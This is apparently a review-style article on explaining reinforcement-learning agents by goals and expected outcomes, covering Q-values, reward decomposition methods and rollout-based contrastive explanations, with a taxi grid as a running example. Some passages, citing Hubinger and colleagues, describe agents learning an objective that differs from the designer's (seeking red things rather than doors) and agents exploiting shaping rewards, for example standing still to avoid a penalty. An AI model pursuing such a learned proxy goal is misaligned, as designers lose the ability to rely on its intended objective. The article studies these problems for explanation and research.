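# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' actions through intended outcomes and goals

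## What does it mean to explain a learned policy by a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have trained agents to play games, move robots and control physical systems. A smaller field, explainable reinforcement learning, tries to make the agents' behaviour understandable. One family of methods explains an action by the future outcome the agent was aiming for, much as a person might explain someone else's errand by its purpose. Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2024.

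A simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares drives north, although its passenger is waiting in the next square to the west. A wall stands between the two squares, so anyone who can see the map would say the taxi is going around the wall to fetch the passenger. That would be true of a human driver in the same spot, but whether it is true of the taxi depends on what the taxi has learned.

### States, rewards and Q-values

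The taxi comes from a standard test task. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. The agent has six possible actions, which are four moves, a pick-up and a drop-off. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. In Farama's documentation for the task, the reward is −1 per step, +20 for delivering the passenger and −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. If the taxi drives into a wall, it stays where it was and the reward is still −1.

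The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. To compare actions it needs some measure of what follows from them, and the usual measure is the Q-value, the total future reward that the agent expects from taking an action and then following its policy:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value in the current state.

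Suppose the way round the wall takes five moves: two north, one west, two south. The pick-up is the sixth action, four more moves reach the destination, and the drop-off is the eleventh action. The first ten actions each give a reward of −1 and the last gives 20, so without discounting (γ = 1) the Q-value of driving north is 10. Driving west into the wall first wastes a step, so its Q-value is 9. With γ = 0.9 the two values fall to about 0.46 and −0.59, but north is still the greedy action.

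Nobody gives the agent these numbers. In Q-learning, a widely used method, it starts with a guess for every pair of state and action and corrects the guess each time it acts:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) uses a rate of 0.4 for this task. At that rate, the first successful drop-off raises the value of that action from 0 to 8, the second raises it to 12.8, and later ones bring it closer to 20. On later trips the move before the drop-off also gains value, and the effect of the fare spreads backwards through the grid. The result is a table of 2,400 Q-values, one for each of the six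 actions in each of the 400 reachable states where the taxi still has work to do. In larger tasks a neural network replaces the table.

### Why the number is not a reason

A Q-value of 10 is a sum of future rewards, and many different futures can have the same sum. Any legal trip of eleven actions that ends in a delivery adds up to 10, whether the passenger is behind a wall or down the street. Yau and colleagues call the Q-value a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but doesn't capture how or why the agent arrived at that value.

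The size of a Q-value doesn't help explain the taxi's behavior either. Multiplying every reward by three changes the two Q-values to 30 and 27, but the taxi drives exactly as before. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue more generally that a reward or value gets its meaning only from the ordering of policies it refers to.

The taxi also needs only the ordering of the values to drive. It looks up six numbers and takes the action with the largest. No entry in the table represents the passenger's arrival or the wall, whose effect is now part of the values of the squares around it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training is over, an agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that trained it. The designer could therefore delete the reward function without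 changing how the taxi drives.

A planner is a different kind of program. In the division that Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, use, planning methods generate decisions from a model of the task, while reinforcement learning works from experience. A planning taxi stores a goal, which in classical planning is simply a condition that a state may or may not satisfy ("the passenger is at the destination"), together with a model of what each action does. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Ask why it drove north and the answer is there to read off: north is the first step of a route, and the route ends in a delivery. (Whether that satisfies a listener whose own map lacks the wall is another problem.)

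Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use for this difference. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal; if it keeps going there, they call the behaviour a habit. In the taxi example, if we cancel the fare, a planner with the revised objective stops fetching passengers at once, but the table-driven taxi keeps delivering them until further training has lowered the old values in its table. By this standard its driving is a habit, although it can still drive to different destinations because the destination is part of the state and training covered every case.

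### Why people ask anyway

People would keep asking the question even if we refused it on these grounds. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations are intent-based, and people explain machines this way too. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and another 382 people judged the explanations. The judges rated explanations by purpose above counterfactual ones, which describe how a change in the scene would have changed the action. The best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how purposive it seemed. Participants also referred to the mental states of self-driving cars as often as to those of human drivers. These ratings measure how satisfying people find explanations,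 but not what they learn from them.

Feature attribution, the most common alternative, identifies the parts of the input that influenced a decision. It can pick out the taxi's position as important, but as Baier and colleagues note, it does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, call such explanations zero-order because they treat the action as a reaction to input. A first-order explanation cites the agent's current goal or objective.

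A good reason to want a first-order explanation is that, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, a purpose is a cause that still holds when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, and anyone told that a taxi is on its way to pick up a passenger will expect the taxi to do the same.

### Four things "its goal" can mean

Suppose that after training has ended, someone builds a new wall across the taxi's route but leaves a longer way round open. The table does not change. In the square below the new wall, the move north still has the highest number, so the taxi drives at the wall, stays where it is, loses 1 point, and repeats this until time runs out. There are at least four answers to what the taxi is now trying to do, because "its goal" can refer to four different things.

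An agent's goal can mean the reward that its designer wrote. This is the official sense in reinforcement learning, where the "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising some reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. In this sense, the stuck taxi still has the goal of prompt delivery, but so does every other taxi trained on the same reward, including those that perform very badly. Citing that goal therefore doesn't explain why a taxi made a particular turn. The reward also doesn't always capture what the designer wanted. Abel and Ho report a theorem that in any finite environment, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no standard reward function, which depends only on the latest state, can capture. For example, a designer might accept only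 policies that turn the same way at every junction, whichever way that is. A standard reward can fail to capture this requirement because it is computed from the present junction alone and takes no account of the last turn.

A second candidate is the outcome on which the agent's learned values are based. The value that favours north came from training trips that went north and ended in a delivery, so in this sense the stuck taxi expects to deliver its passenger. Yau and colleagues call this an intended outcome, and they record it during training in a table called a belief map. The expectation can be badly out of date. They list several reasons why learned values can differ from what actually happens, including chance in the environment, systematic bias in the learning method, and a difference between the training environment and the one where the agent now acts, such as the new wall.

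The outcome that the behaviour produces is different again, and here it is a taxi pressed against a wall. Hubinger and colleagues define a behavioural objective as the one an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. They concede that any system trivially has one. Even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Behaviour is also consistent with too many candidate goals. Only a delivery ends the taxi's trip before time runs out, so "deliver the passenger" and "end the trip" fit every successful run equally well.

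*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this difficulty with a mouse in a maze. One proposed measure of the mouse's directedness towards cheese is how well the hypothesis that it is optimising for cheese predicts its moves. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good under that hypothesis, so aimless wandering looks the same as pursuit. If there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. This seems too strong when comparing two specific goals, because an experimenter can often build a situation in which they predict different behaviour, but they are right that there are always more candidate goals.

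Finally, the phrase can refer to something represented inside the agent, which its computation uses to select actions. The table-driven taxi has no such representation. Whether a neural network has one is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a network that searches over plans and scores them by an objective of its own, and that whether it does so is a fact about its internal structure that cannot be settled from its behaviour. Researchers now look for such representations inside networks. For instance, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a coarse map with an approximate goal location from a language model as it navigated a grid.

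### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Even when the meaning of "goal" is fixed, an explanation can address the wrong thing. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things to explain. Explaining behaviour means explaining why the agent took an action. Explaining an outcome means explaining what the behaviour led to, which they measure by expected return, the expected discounted total of future reward. Explaining a prediction means explaining the agent's or an observer's estimate of that outcome.

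Their example is a car that steers by road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, but turning left also leads to the destination in the same distance. Each action subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. They then use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors, to calculate how much credit the arrow deserves.

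If a car obeys the arrow when it is visible and otherwise picks a direction at random, the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so its credit for the behaviour is 0.5. Its credit for the outcome is 0 because either turn yields 8. Its credit for the prediction is −0.25. An observer who could not see the sign would guess 8.5, the average over the two junctions. The arrow and the distance are each enough to identify the first junction, so each gets half of the drop from 8.5 to 8.

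The same arrow at the same junction therefore gets three different scores, all of them correct. It would be false to say that the car "turned right to get there sooner", however natural that sounds, because turning right saved no time. Beechey and colleagues assign credit to observed features, not goals, but goal explanations can cause the same confusion. Describing the futures behind a Q-value explains a prediction, while describing where the policy leads explains an outcome. A greedy agent's predictions determine its action only through their ranking, so raising all six of the taxi's Q-values equally changes every prediction but not the action.

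### Four tests of a goal explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) cautions against after-the-fact rationalisations that are plausible but not valid, because they can create trust that isn't based on how the agent decides. Four tests guard against different versions of this failure.

- An explanation has *value consistency* if its quantities add up to the values by which the agent ranks its actions. "Ten steps at a cost of 1, then a fare of 20" passes for a Q-value of 10.
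- It has *behavioural accuracy* if the outcome it names is what following the policy in fact brings about. "It is going to deliver the passenger" passes on the old map and fails once the new wall is up.
- It identifies a *causal role* if changing the thing it cites inside the agent would change the action. The taxi's table entries pass, since swapping the top two numbers in a state makes the taxi act differently there. A stored wish to help passengers fails, since there is none to change.
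- It shows *persistence under change* if the agent still pursues the named goal when the situation differs from training.

An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why the last test is needed. An agent is trained to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In the training mazes, both goals lead to the same rewards and the same final square, so either description can pass the tests of value consistency and behavioural accuracy. Distinguishing them requires a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

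## Which kinds of reward did the agent expect from its choice?

Ordinary Q-learning learns only a total value for each action, such as the taxi's 10 for driving north. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate, so the agent learns one value for the time it will spend and another for the fare it will earn. Without discounting, driving north has a time value of −10 and a fare value of 20, while driving west into the wall has −11 and 20. The agent ranks north higher because that route saves a step. The fare doesn't affect this choice, because the agent expects to earn it either way.

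### One Q-function for each component

The method needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, or reward components. Designers often write rewards this way already. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the example of the video game Dota 2, where the training reward added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. The designer knows these parts, but the usual training program adds them together before the agent receives anything. In reward decomposition the agent receives the whole list:

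R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

It then learns a separate Q-function for each component c. Q_c(s, a) is like the ordinary Q-value, except that it counts only rewards of that component. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove this for weighted sums too in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They add that each component can be a complicated, non-linear function of the state, so requiring a sum is less restrictive than it seems.

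The proof assumes that every Q_c describes the same policy. Some of the best-known algorithms for decomposed rewards break that assumption.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers originally split rewards to make learning easier. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central program added up the subagents' Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest sum. In some tasks, most of the state had no bearing on a subagent's reward, so the subagent could ignore it.

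van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea to the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their architecture, HRA, gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function. The full game has around 10⁷⁷ states, but each of HRA's roughly 1,800 small value functions had to cover only about a thousand. From the standard start HRA scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning system.

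Each of those 1,800 values measured how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach a certain spot by moving at random. The trained agent didn't move at random, so the values would have made poor explanations of its actions, though nobody intended them for that purpose. Their sum still ranked the actions well enough to win points.

The idea of explaining a choice by its expected rewards came from planning. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) used planners with a complete model of the task, which let them calculate how often each rewarded situation would come up under the optimal policy and multiply that frequency by the reward. Their program then showed the user the smallest set of these products that proved the recommended action was best. For a system that advised undergraduates on courses, one product was enough in 134 cases,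 and the other 48 needed two. A system that helped people with dementia wash their hands needed two to six of a possible 19.

In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They let programmers label each reward with a type, and used the learned value of each type to explain why the program preferred one option to another. Because people would now read these values, it mattered whether they were correct, and Juozapaitis and several of the same colleagues worked on that problem in 2019.

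### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that all correct each component's value in the same way:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning correction with r_c, the reward of type c, in place of the whole reward. The algorithms differ only in a′, the next action assumed in the update.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update | What Q_c predicts after training |
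|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Q_c, picked separately for each component | Reward of type c if the agent pursued only type c from then on |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next during training, random ones included | Reward of type c under the policy used in training |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all components | Reward of type c under the greedy policy |

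Russell and Zimdars showed that the second rule is sound for their subagents. Its drawback for explanation is that a learning agent has to take some random actions to find out what they do, and people usually switch these off once training ends. Suppose the agent learned to walk along a cliff edge while taking one random step in ten. Its cliff component then includes the risk of randomly stepping over the edge, even after the random steps are switched off. Reducing the random steps during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

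The third rule is drQ, short for decomposed reward Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an older algorithm for teams of agents. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues had proposed the same kind of update, which they called "empathic" planning, to remedy a serious fault in HRA's rule.

### An agent that waits forever

The fault shows up in a task with one state and three actions. Going left gives a type A reward of 10, going right gives a type B reward of 10, and either action ends the episode. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9.

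| Action | HRA, type A | HRA, type B | HRA total | drQ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

HRA values waiting separately for each type. For type A, the best action after waiting is left, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. For type B, it is right, which also gives 9. HRA adds these to get 18, even though the agent can't receive both payments, since either one ends the episode. Because 18 is more than 10, the agent waits. Waiting leaves it in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting and never earns anything.

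Under drQ, both components must use the same next action. If that action is "left", waiting is worth 9 of type A and 0 of type B, for a total of 9, so the agent immediately takes one of the payments.

Left and right tie in this example, so the 9 could equally belong to type B. The total is the same either way, but how the program breaks ties determines which kind of reward appears in an explanation of what the agent expected from waiting.

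Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, HRA's rule values waiting at γr₁ + γr₂, so the agent waits whenever the discount factor γ is greater than the larger reward's share of the total. With equal rewards, any γ above 0.5 is enough. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. But they note that a coin toss would save the donkey, whose two options are equally good, while adding randomness doesn't help the agent, because it values waiting strictly more than taking either reward.

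They also found attractors in a less artificial task, a small maze game called Pac-Boy with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. With HRA's rule and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. At 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but a low discount factor also makes distant rewards very small. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, this version could no longer detect distant fruit, while the version with the empathic update kept performing well under much stronger noise.

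### What drQ guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, for every component, state and action, drQ's estimate Q_c(s, a) converges with probability 1 to the value of that component under the optimal policy. The theorem applies to agents that store their values in a table, with finitely many states and actions, and it has the same two conditions as the standard theorem for Q-learning. First, the agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often. Second, the learning rates αₜ must have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct an error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the second condition, but a fixed rate such as 0.4 doesn't.

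The proof takes more work than the one for ordinary Q-learning, which relies on each update bringing the values closer to the correct ones by a fixed proportion. This may not hold for a single component early in training, because its target depends on the overall greedy action, which can change whenever another component changes. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it does hold after a finite number of updates.

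The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which most applications need. Laroche and colleagues' proof for the empathic update also requires every component to have access to the full state. A component that sees only the part of the state relevant to its own reward can't predict the whole agent's next action. But decomposition speeds up learning mainly because it narrows the state each component sees, so a designer may have to give up some speed to get trustworthy explanations.

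### Comparing two actions

Component values are most useful for a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this action rather than that one?". Erwig and colleagues define the reward difference explanation, or RDX, as the list of differences between the two actions, one for each component:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive entry is a reason for a₁ and a negative entry is a reason for a₂. People usually see the entries in a bar chart.

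The chart gets hard to read when there are many components, so Erwig and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Juozapaitis and colleagues later extended it to cover the reasons against the choice. Suppose a delivery robot takes a riverside path instead of the main road, and the differences are +4 for safety, +3 for battery use, +1 for noise, −3 for punctuality and −2 for wheel wear.

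1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Punctuality and wear come to 5.
2. Find the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than that. Safety alone gives 4, which is too little. Safety and battery use give 7, so these two form the positive part of the explanation, and noise drops out.
3. Take the smallest member out of that set. This leaves 4, an advantage that is just too small.
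4. Find the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is greater than 4. Punctuality has a size of only 3, so wear has to be included as well.

The robot's explanation is therefore that safety and battery use outweighed punctuality and wear. The negative part explains why safety alone wasn't enough, since the two disadvantages add up to more than safety's advantage of 4. When an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both parts empty.

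This explanation is less demanding than the one by Khan and colleagues, which has to show that the chosen action beats every alternative under worst-case assumptions about anything left out. Comparing only two actions keeps the explanation short. In the test by Erwig and colleagues, an agent collected fruit from eight places on a grid where lightning could strike, so there were nine reward types, one for each place and one for lightning. When the agent moved right instead of left, its expected advantage of 0.14 on a single fruit outweighed all the expected losses, which totaled about 0.12. One reward type was enough to outweigh the losses in the vast majority of comparisons.

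### Phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three algorithms on Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The agent loses 10 points for stepping on a cliff, gains 10 for gold and gains 15 for the better chest. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, so they could compare each learned component value with the true value under the agent's current policy.

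The drQ and drSARSA agents both learned the best route, and their component values were almost exactly correct. The experiment therefore doesn't support the concern about random steps in drSARSA, at least for this grid. HRA learned neither the best route nor accurate component values. Its agent walked to the cell directly below the treasure, turned right into the edge of the grid, and stayed there until time ran out.

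HRA's component values for the step up to the treasure predicted reward only from the treasure. For each of the other three actions, they predicted nearly as much reward from the treasure plus some from the gold, because the episode would continue and the agent could still fetch the gold. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step reduces its value by only 1%, far less than the gold seems to add. The agent faces the same comparison at the next step, so it never collects the treasure or the gold.

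The explanation "it stayed there for the gold" passes two of the four tests. It has value consistency, because the component values add up to the totals by which the agent ranks its actions. The gold value also has a causal role, since deleting it would send the agent up to the treasure. But the explanation fails on behavioural accuracy, because the agent never gets any gold. A bar chart of HRA's values can therefore show correctly why the agent acted but be wrong about what it will get.

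Later work hasn't always taken this into account. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) still builds on HRA. It checks that an HRA agent learns about as well as an ordinary one in a highway-driving task, but an agent can drive well even when its component values describe futures it will never reach.

### Why the lander fires its engine

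The second case study used Lunar Lander, a standard task in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. At each step, it fires its main engine, its left or right engine, or none. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses a few for using fuel. Designers also add shaping rewards to guide the agent before it has ever managed to land. It earns these for staying upright, slowing down, getting closer to the pad and touching the ground with its legs. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave each of these rewards and penalties its own component, for a total of eight.

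In a typical state near the pad, with the lander just above the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation for the drQ agent firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty contributed little to the agent's component values, although someone watching would probably say that the lander was trying not to crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same pattern at other decision points and in the drSARSA agent. They warn that the shaping rewards had come to dominate the rewards the designer cared about.

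At least part of this result may have a more innocent explanation. The value of doing nothing is calculated assuming that the agent idles for one step and then returns to its usual policy. A competent lander can nearly always recover from one idle step, so the expected crash penalty barely changes, however large it is. Similarly, the fare is the whole purpose of the taxi's trip, but it contributes nothing to the difference in expected reward between going north and going west. Reward differences show which rewards favour one action over another at a single moment, and these can be minor compared with what the behaviour as a whole achieves.

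The HRA agent crashed, either toppling over or flying off the top of the screen. It valued doing nothing above firing an engine because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. It learned each component independently of the others, and a quick crash ends all the smaller penalties.

Decomposition also exposed a programming problem that a single total would have hidden. HRA predicted large positive values for some components that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the program that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, Adam accidentally produced small positive values, and the errors grew because each update builds on earlier estimates.

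### Large values and influential values

MacGlashan and colleagues extended reward decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. These methods can handle continuous actions, such as the exact thrust of an engine. In the decomposed version, the critic has one output for each reward component. A simple implementation performed worse than the same algorithm without decomposition, but after two changes to the training procedure, it matched or slightly beat that algorithm on a set of standard tasks.

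They also introduced a measure called influence. To compute it, they remove a component from the total and see how much this changes the direction and size of the agent's next policy improvement. A component such as the taxi's fare can have a very large value and almost no influence, because the agent will receive that reward whatever it does. In a chart of component values for the chosen action alone, the fare would have the tallest bar, and a reader might well think it was the reason for the turn.

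In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training, which fits the earlier finding. The influence of avoiding a crash was strong at first but weakened later. Influence could also shift between rewards within a single episode. When a two-legged robot crossed rough ground, the reward for moving forward usually had the most influence, but the penalty for falling had more when the robot was about to drop into a pit.

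MacGlashan and colleagues looked for faults in agents partly by comparing each component's prediction with the reward that followed, which directly tests behavioural accuracy. The lander's predictions were mostly good, but its prediction of the landing bonus went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during that time, so the agent could not predict how soon the bonus would come. Adding a timer to the observations markedly improved the predictions.

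MacGlashan and colleagues used the walking robot to show that component values can also help fix a training problem. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. The robot had learned to avoid falling by standing still. They reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it to 1 as training went on, and the robot began to make progress sooner.

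### Who names the components?

These explanations depend on someone having divided the reward into parts that people can understand. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that any reward function can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had recorded safety as two components, one for pedestrians and one for traffic, with a difference of +2 each. The robot's overall values and route would stay the same, but battery use and one kind of safety would together give 5, which is not greater than the disadvantages of 5, so the explanation would need a third reason.

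Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* that most robotic tasks give only a single signal for success or failure, which has no useful parts. They designed tasks in which the reward's components come from the properties of objects. In one, a robot arm has to pick up cubes, but not bowls, in a set order of colours. Each action is a whole grasp at a chosen point, because a movement such as "left" could be the start of reaching for any of several objects.

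In one example, the arm picks a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516 over a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The difference is +0.54 for colour and −0.23 for shape. A language model given the component values attributed the choice to colour, which is reasonable. But both objects are cubes, so it is unclear why the shape value is 0.23 higher for the red one. Although the "shape" component was trained on a reward for shape, the network may have learned to respond to something else, such as how easy the object is to grasp.

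The maze agent that learned from red doors raises the same problem. Its designer would call the reward component "reaching the door", and that name would appear on every bar chart, even if the agent had learned to seek red things. Accurate component values on the training mazes are no evidence that the agent would still head for the door if the mazes changed. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses part of this problem by looking for the factors in the state that are causally sufficient for each reward component.

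Decomposition, as Milani and colleagues describe it, also has to be done before the agent starts learning, so it can't help someone who has only a finished agent. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having a language model rewrite the reward function's Python code so that it returns named components. A simulator then runs the trained policy and records each component over time. The method was tried on an agent that controls water levels in connected tanks. The agent's reward has one term for each of two target levels and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. Asked what the agent was trying to achieve at one point, the system answered that it was mainly reducing the error in the second tank, although this took some extra control effort.

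This works without retraining, though it still requires the reward code and a simulator. The numbers now come from running the policy, so they describe an outcome rather than the agent's own estimates, and its Q-values could have been quite different. Kim and colleagues measured how often their system chose the right explanation tool and how well it wrote alternative policies, but not whether its decompositions were correct. At least one check would be simple, since the components must add up to the original reward at every step.

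Other recent work applies the established definitions to new tasks. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations for several agents that adjust video compression. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a player's action into expected amounts of tactically meaningful features and a set of weights. An analyst can change the weights afterwards and see how the ranking of actions changes. However, the expected amounts still describe how players went on to behave in the recorded matches. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that their own method has a similar limit, because new weights can be used to re-evaluate the old policy but not to predict what an agent trained on those weights would do.

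Much of the work from 2026 uses reward decomposition to train language models rather than to explain them, which is close to its original purpose. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), a model that interprets search queries produced better search rankings when it learned from separate rewards for each part of its task than from the final search result alone. *STAR-OPD* (2026), on extracting opinions from text, likewise reports weaker results after merging the main components into one score. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025), "reward decomposition" has a different meaning: dividing one overall rating of a conversation among its turns, which splits the reward by time rather than by kind.

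### A kind of reward is not an event

Even accurate, well-named components can leave out the reason for a difference in reward. The taxi prefers north to west by one point on the time component because of a wall. A passenger who doesn't know about the wall would learn from this component that west is slower, but not why. Later methods let the agent predict any feature the designer chooses, not just rewards, but the designer still has to think of the wall beforehand.

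Discounting makes the numbers harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.9, the taxi's advantage for driving north is about 0.70 in fare and 0.35 in time. The fare is the same 20 points and arrives one step earlier, but these numbers make it look as if the taxi goes north mostly for a better fare.

Probability has a similar effect. Suppose a crash gives the lander a reward of −100, the discount factor is 0.99, and the crash component has a value of −20. The lander could have a one-in-five chance of crashing at the next step, or it could be certain to crash in about 160 steps. Most people would want to know which, but the component value is the same for both.

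## What happens if the agent's policy is simulated forward?

The lander's crash value doesn't show when a crash would happen, but anyone with a simulator can find out by watching the agent act in it. Researchers call such a simulated run a rollout. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to use rollouts to give conversational answers to questions such as "why did you go up and not right?". The method doesn't change how the agent learns, so it also works on an agent that has finished training.

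### From a rollout to a sentence

Their example is a grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. Each step costs a little, and a step in the forest costs slightly more. One part of the grid contains traps and a monster, which starts moving towards the agent as soon as the agent enters that part. Stepping into a trap or next to the monster ends the episode with a large penalty, while reaching the goal earns a large reward. The agent works only with coordinates, the contents of neighbouring squares and numerical rewards, so its raw data would make a poor explanation. The method therefore has five steps:

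1. Obtain a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. If the task doesn't come with one, a separate program can learn it from experience.
2. Start in the current state, take the action that the policy picks, let the model supply the next state, and repeat this for n steps. If several next states are possible, take the most probable one.
3. Translate the result into human concepts. Classifiers label each state with descriptions such as "next to a trap" and each action with an outcome such as "at the goal" or "in the forest".
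4. Flag each outcome as good or bad.
5. Put the most common action, the situations and the outcomes into a sentence template.

The completed template might read: "For the next ten actions I will mostly move right. I will come across a forest and a wall. This will bring me to the goal, but also into the forest."

The designer sets the flags, which affect only the wording. If the designer had forgotten to give the forest a penalty, the agent would be indifferent to it, yet the words "but also" would still present the forest as a drawback worth accepting to reach the goal.

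### Turning "why not?" into a policy

Suppose a user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. To answer, the program needs a second policy to simulate, one that follows the user's suggestion. This is the foil policy. Van der Waa and colleagues build it by adding two sets of values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the agent's learned Q-values. Q_I contains bonuses for the actions in the user's question, here "right" in open squares and "up" beside the wall. The foil policy then picks actions from Q_f the same way the agent picks them from Q_t.

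Suppose at the start "up" has a learned value of 6 and "right" has 4. A bonus of 3 raises "right" to 7, so the foil policy goes right. The bonus shrinks as the agent moves away from the starting state. At distance d, it is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where σ is a number the designer chooses. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus is left, or about 1.1. If the learned values there are still 6 and 4, "right" is now worth 5.1 and the policy goes up. The simulation should run for at least 3σ steps, by which point the bonus has practically vanished and the agent is back to its usual behaviour.

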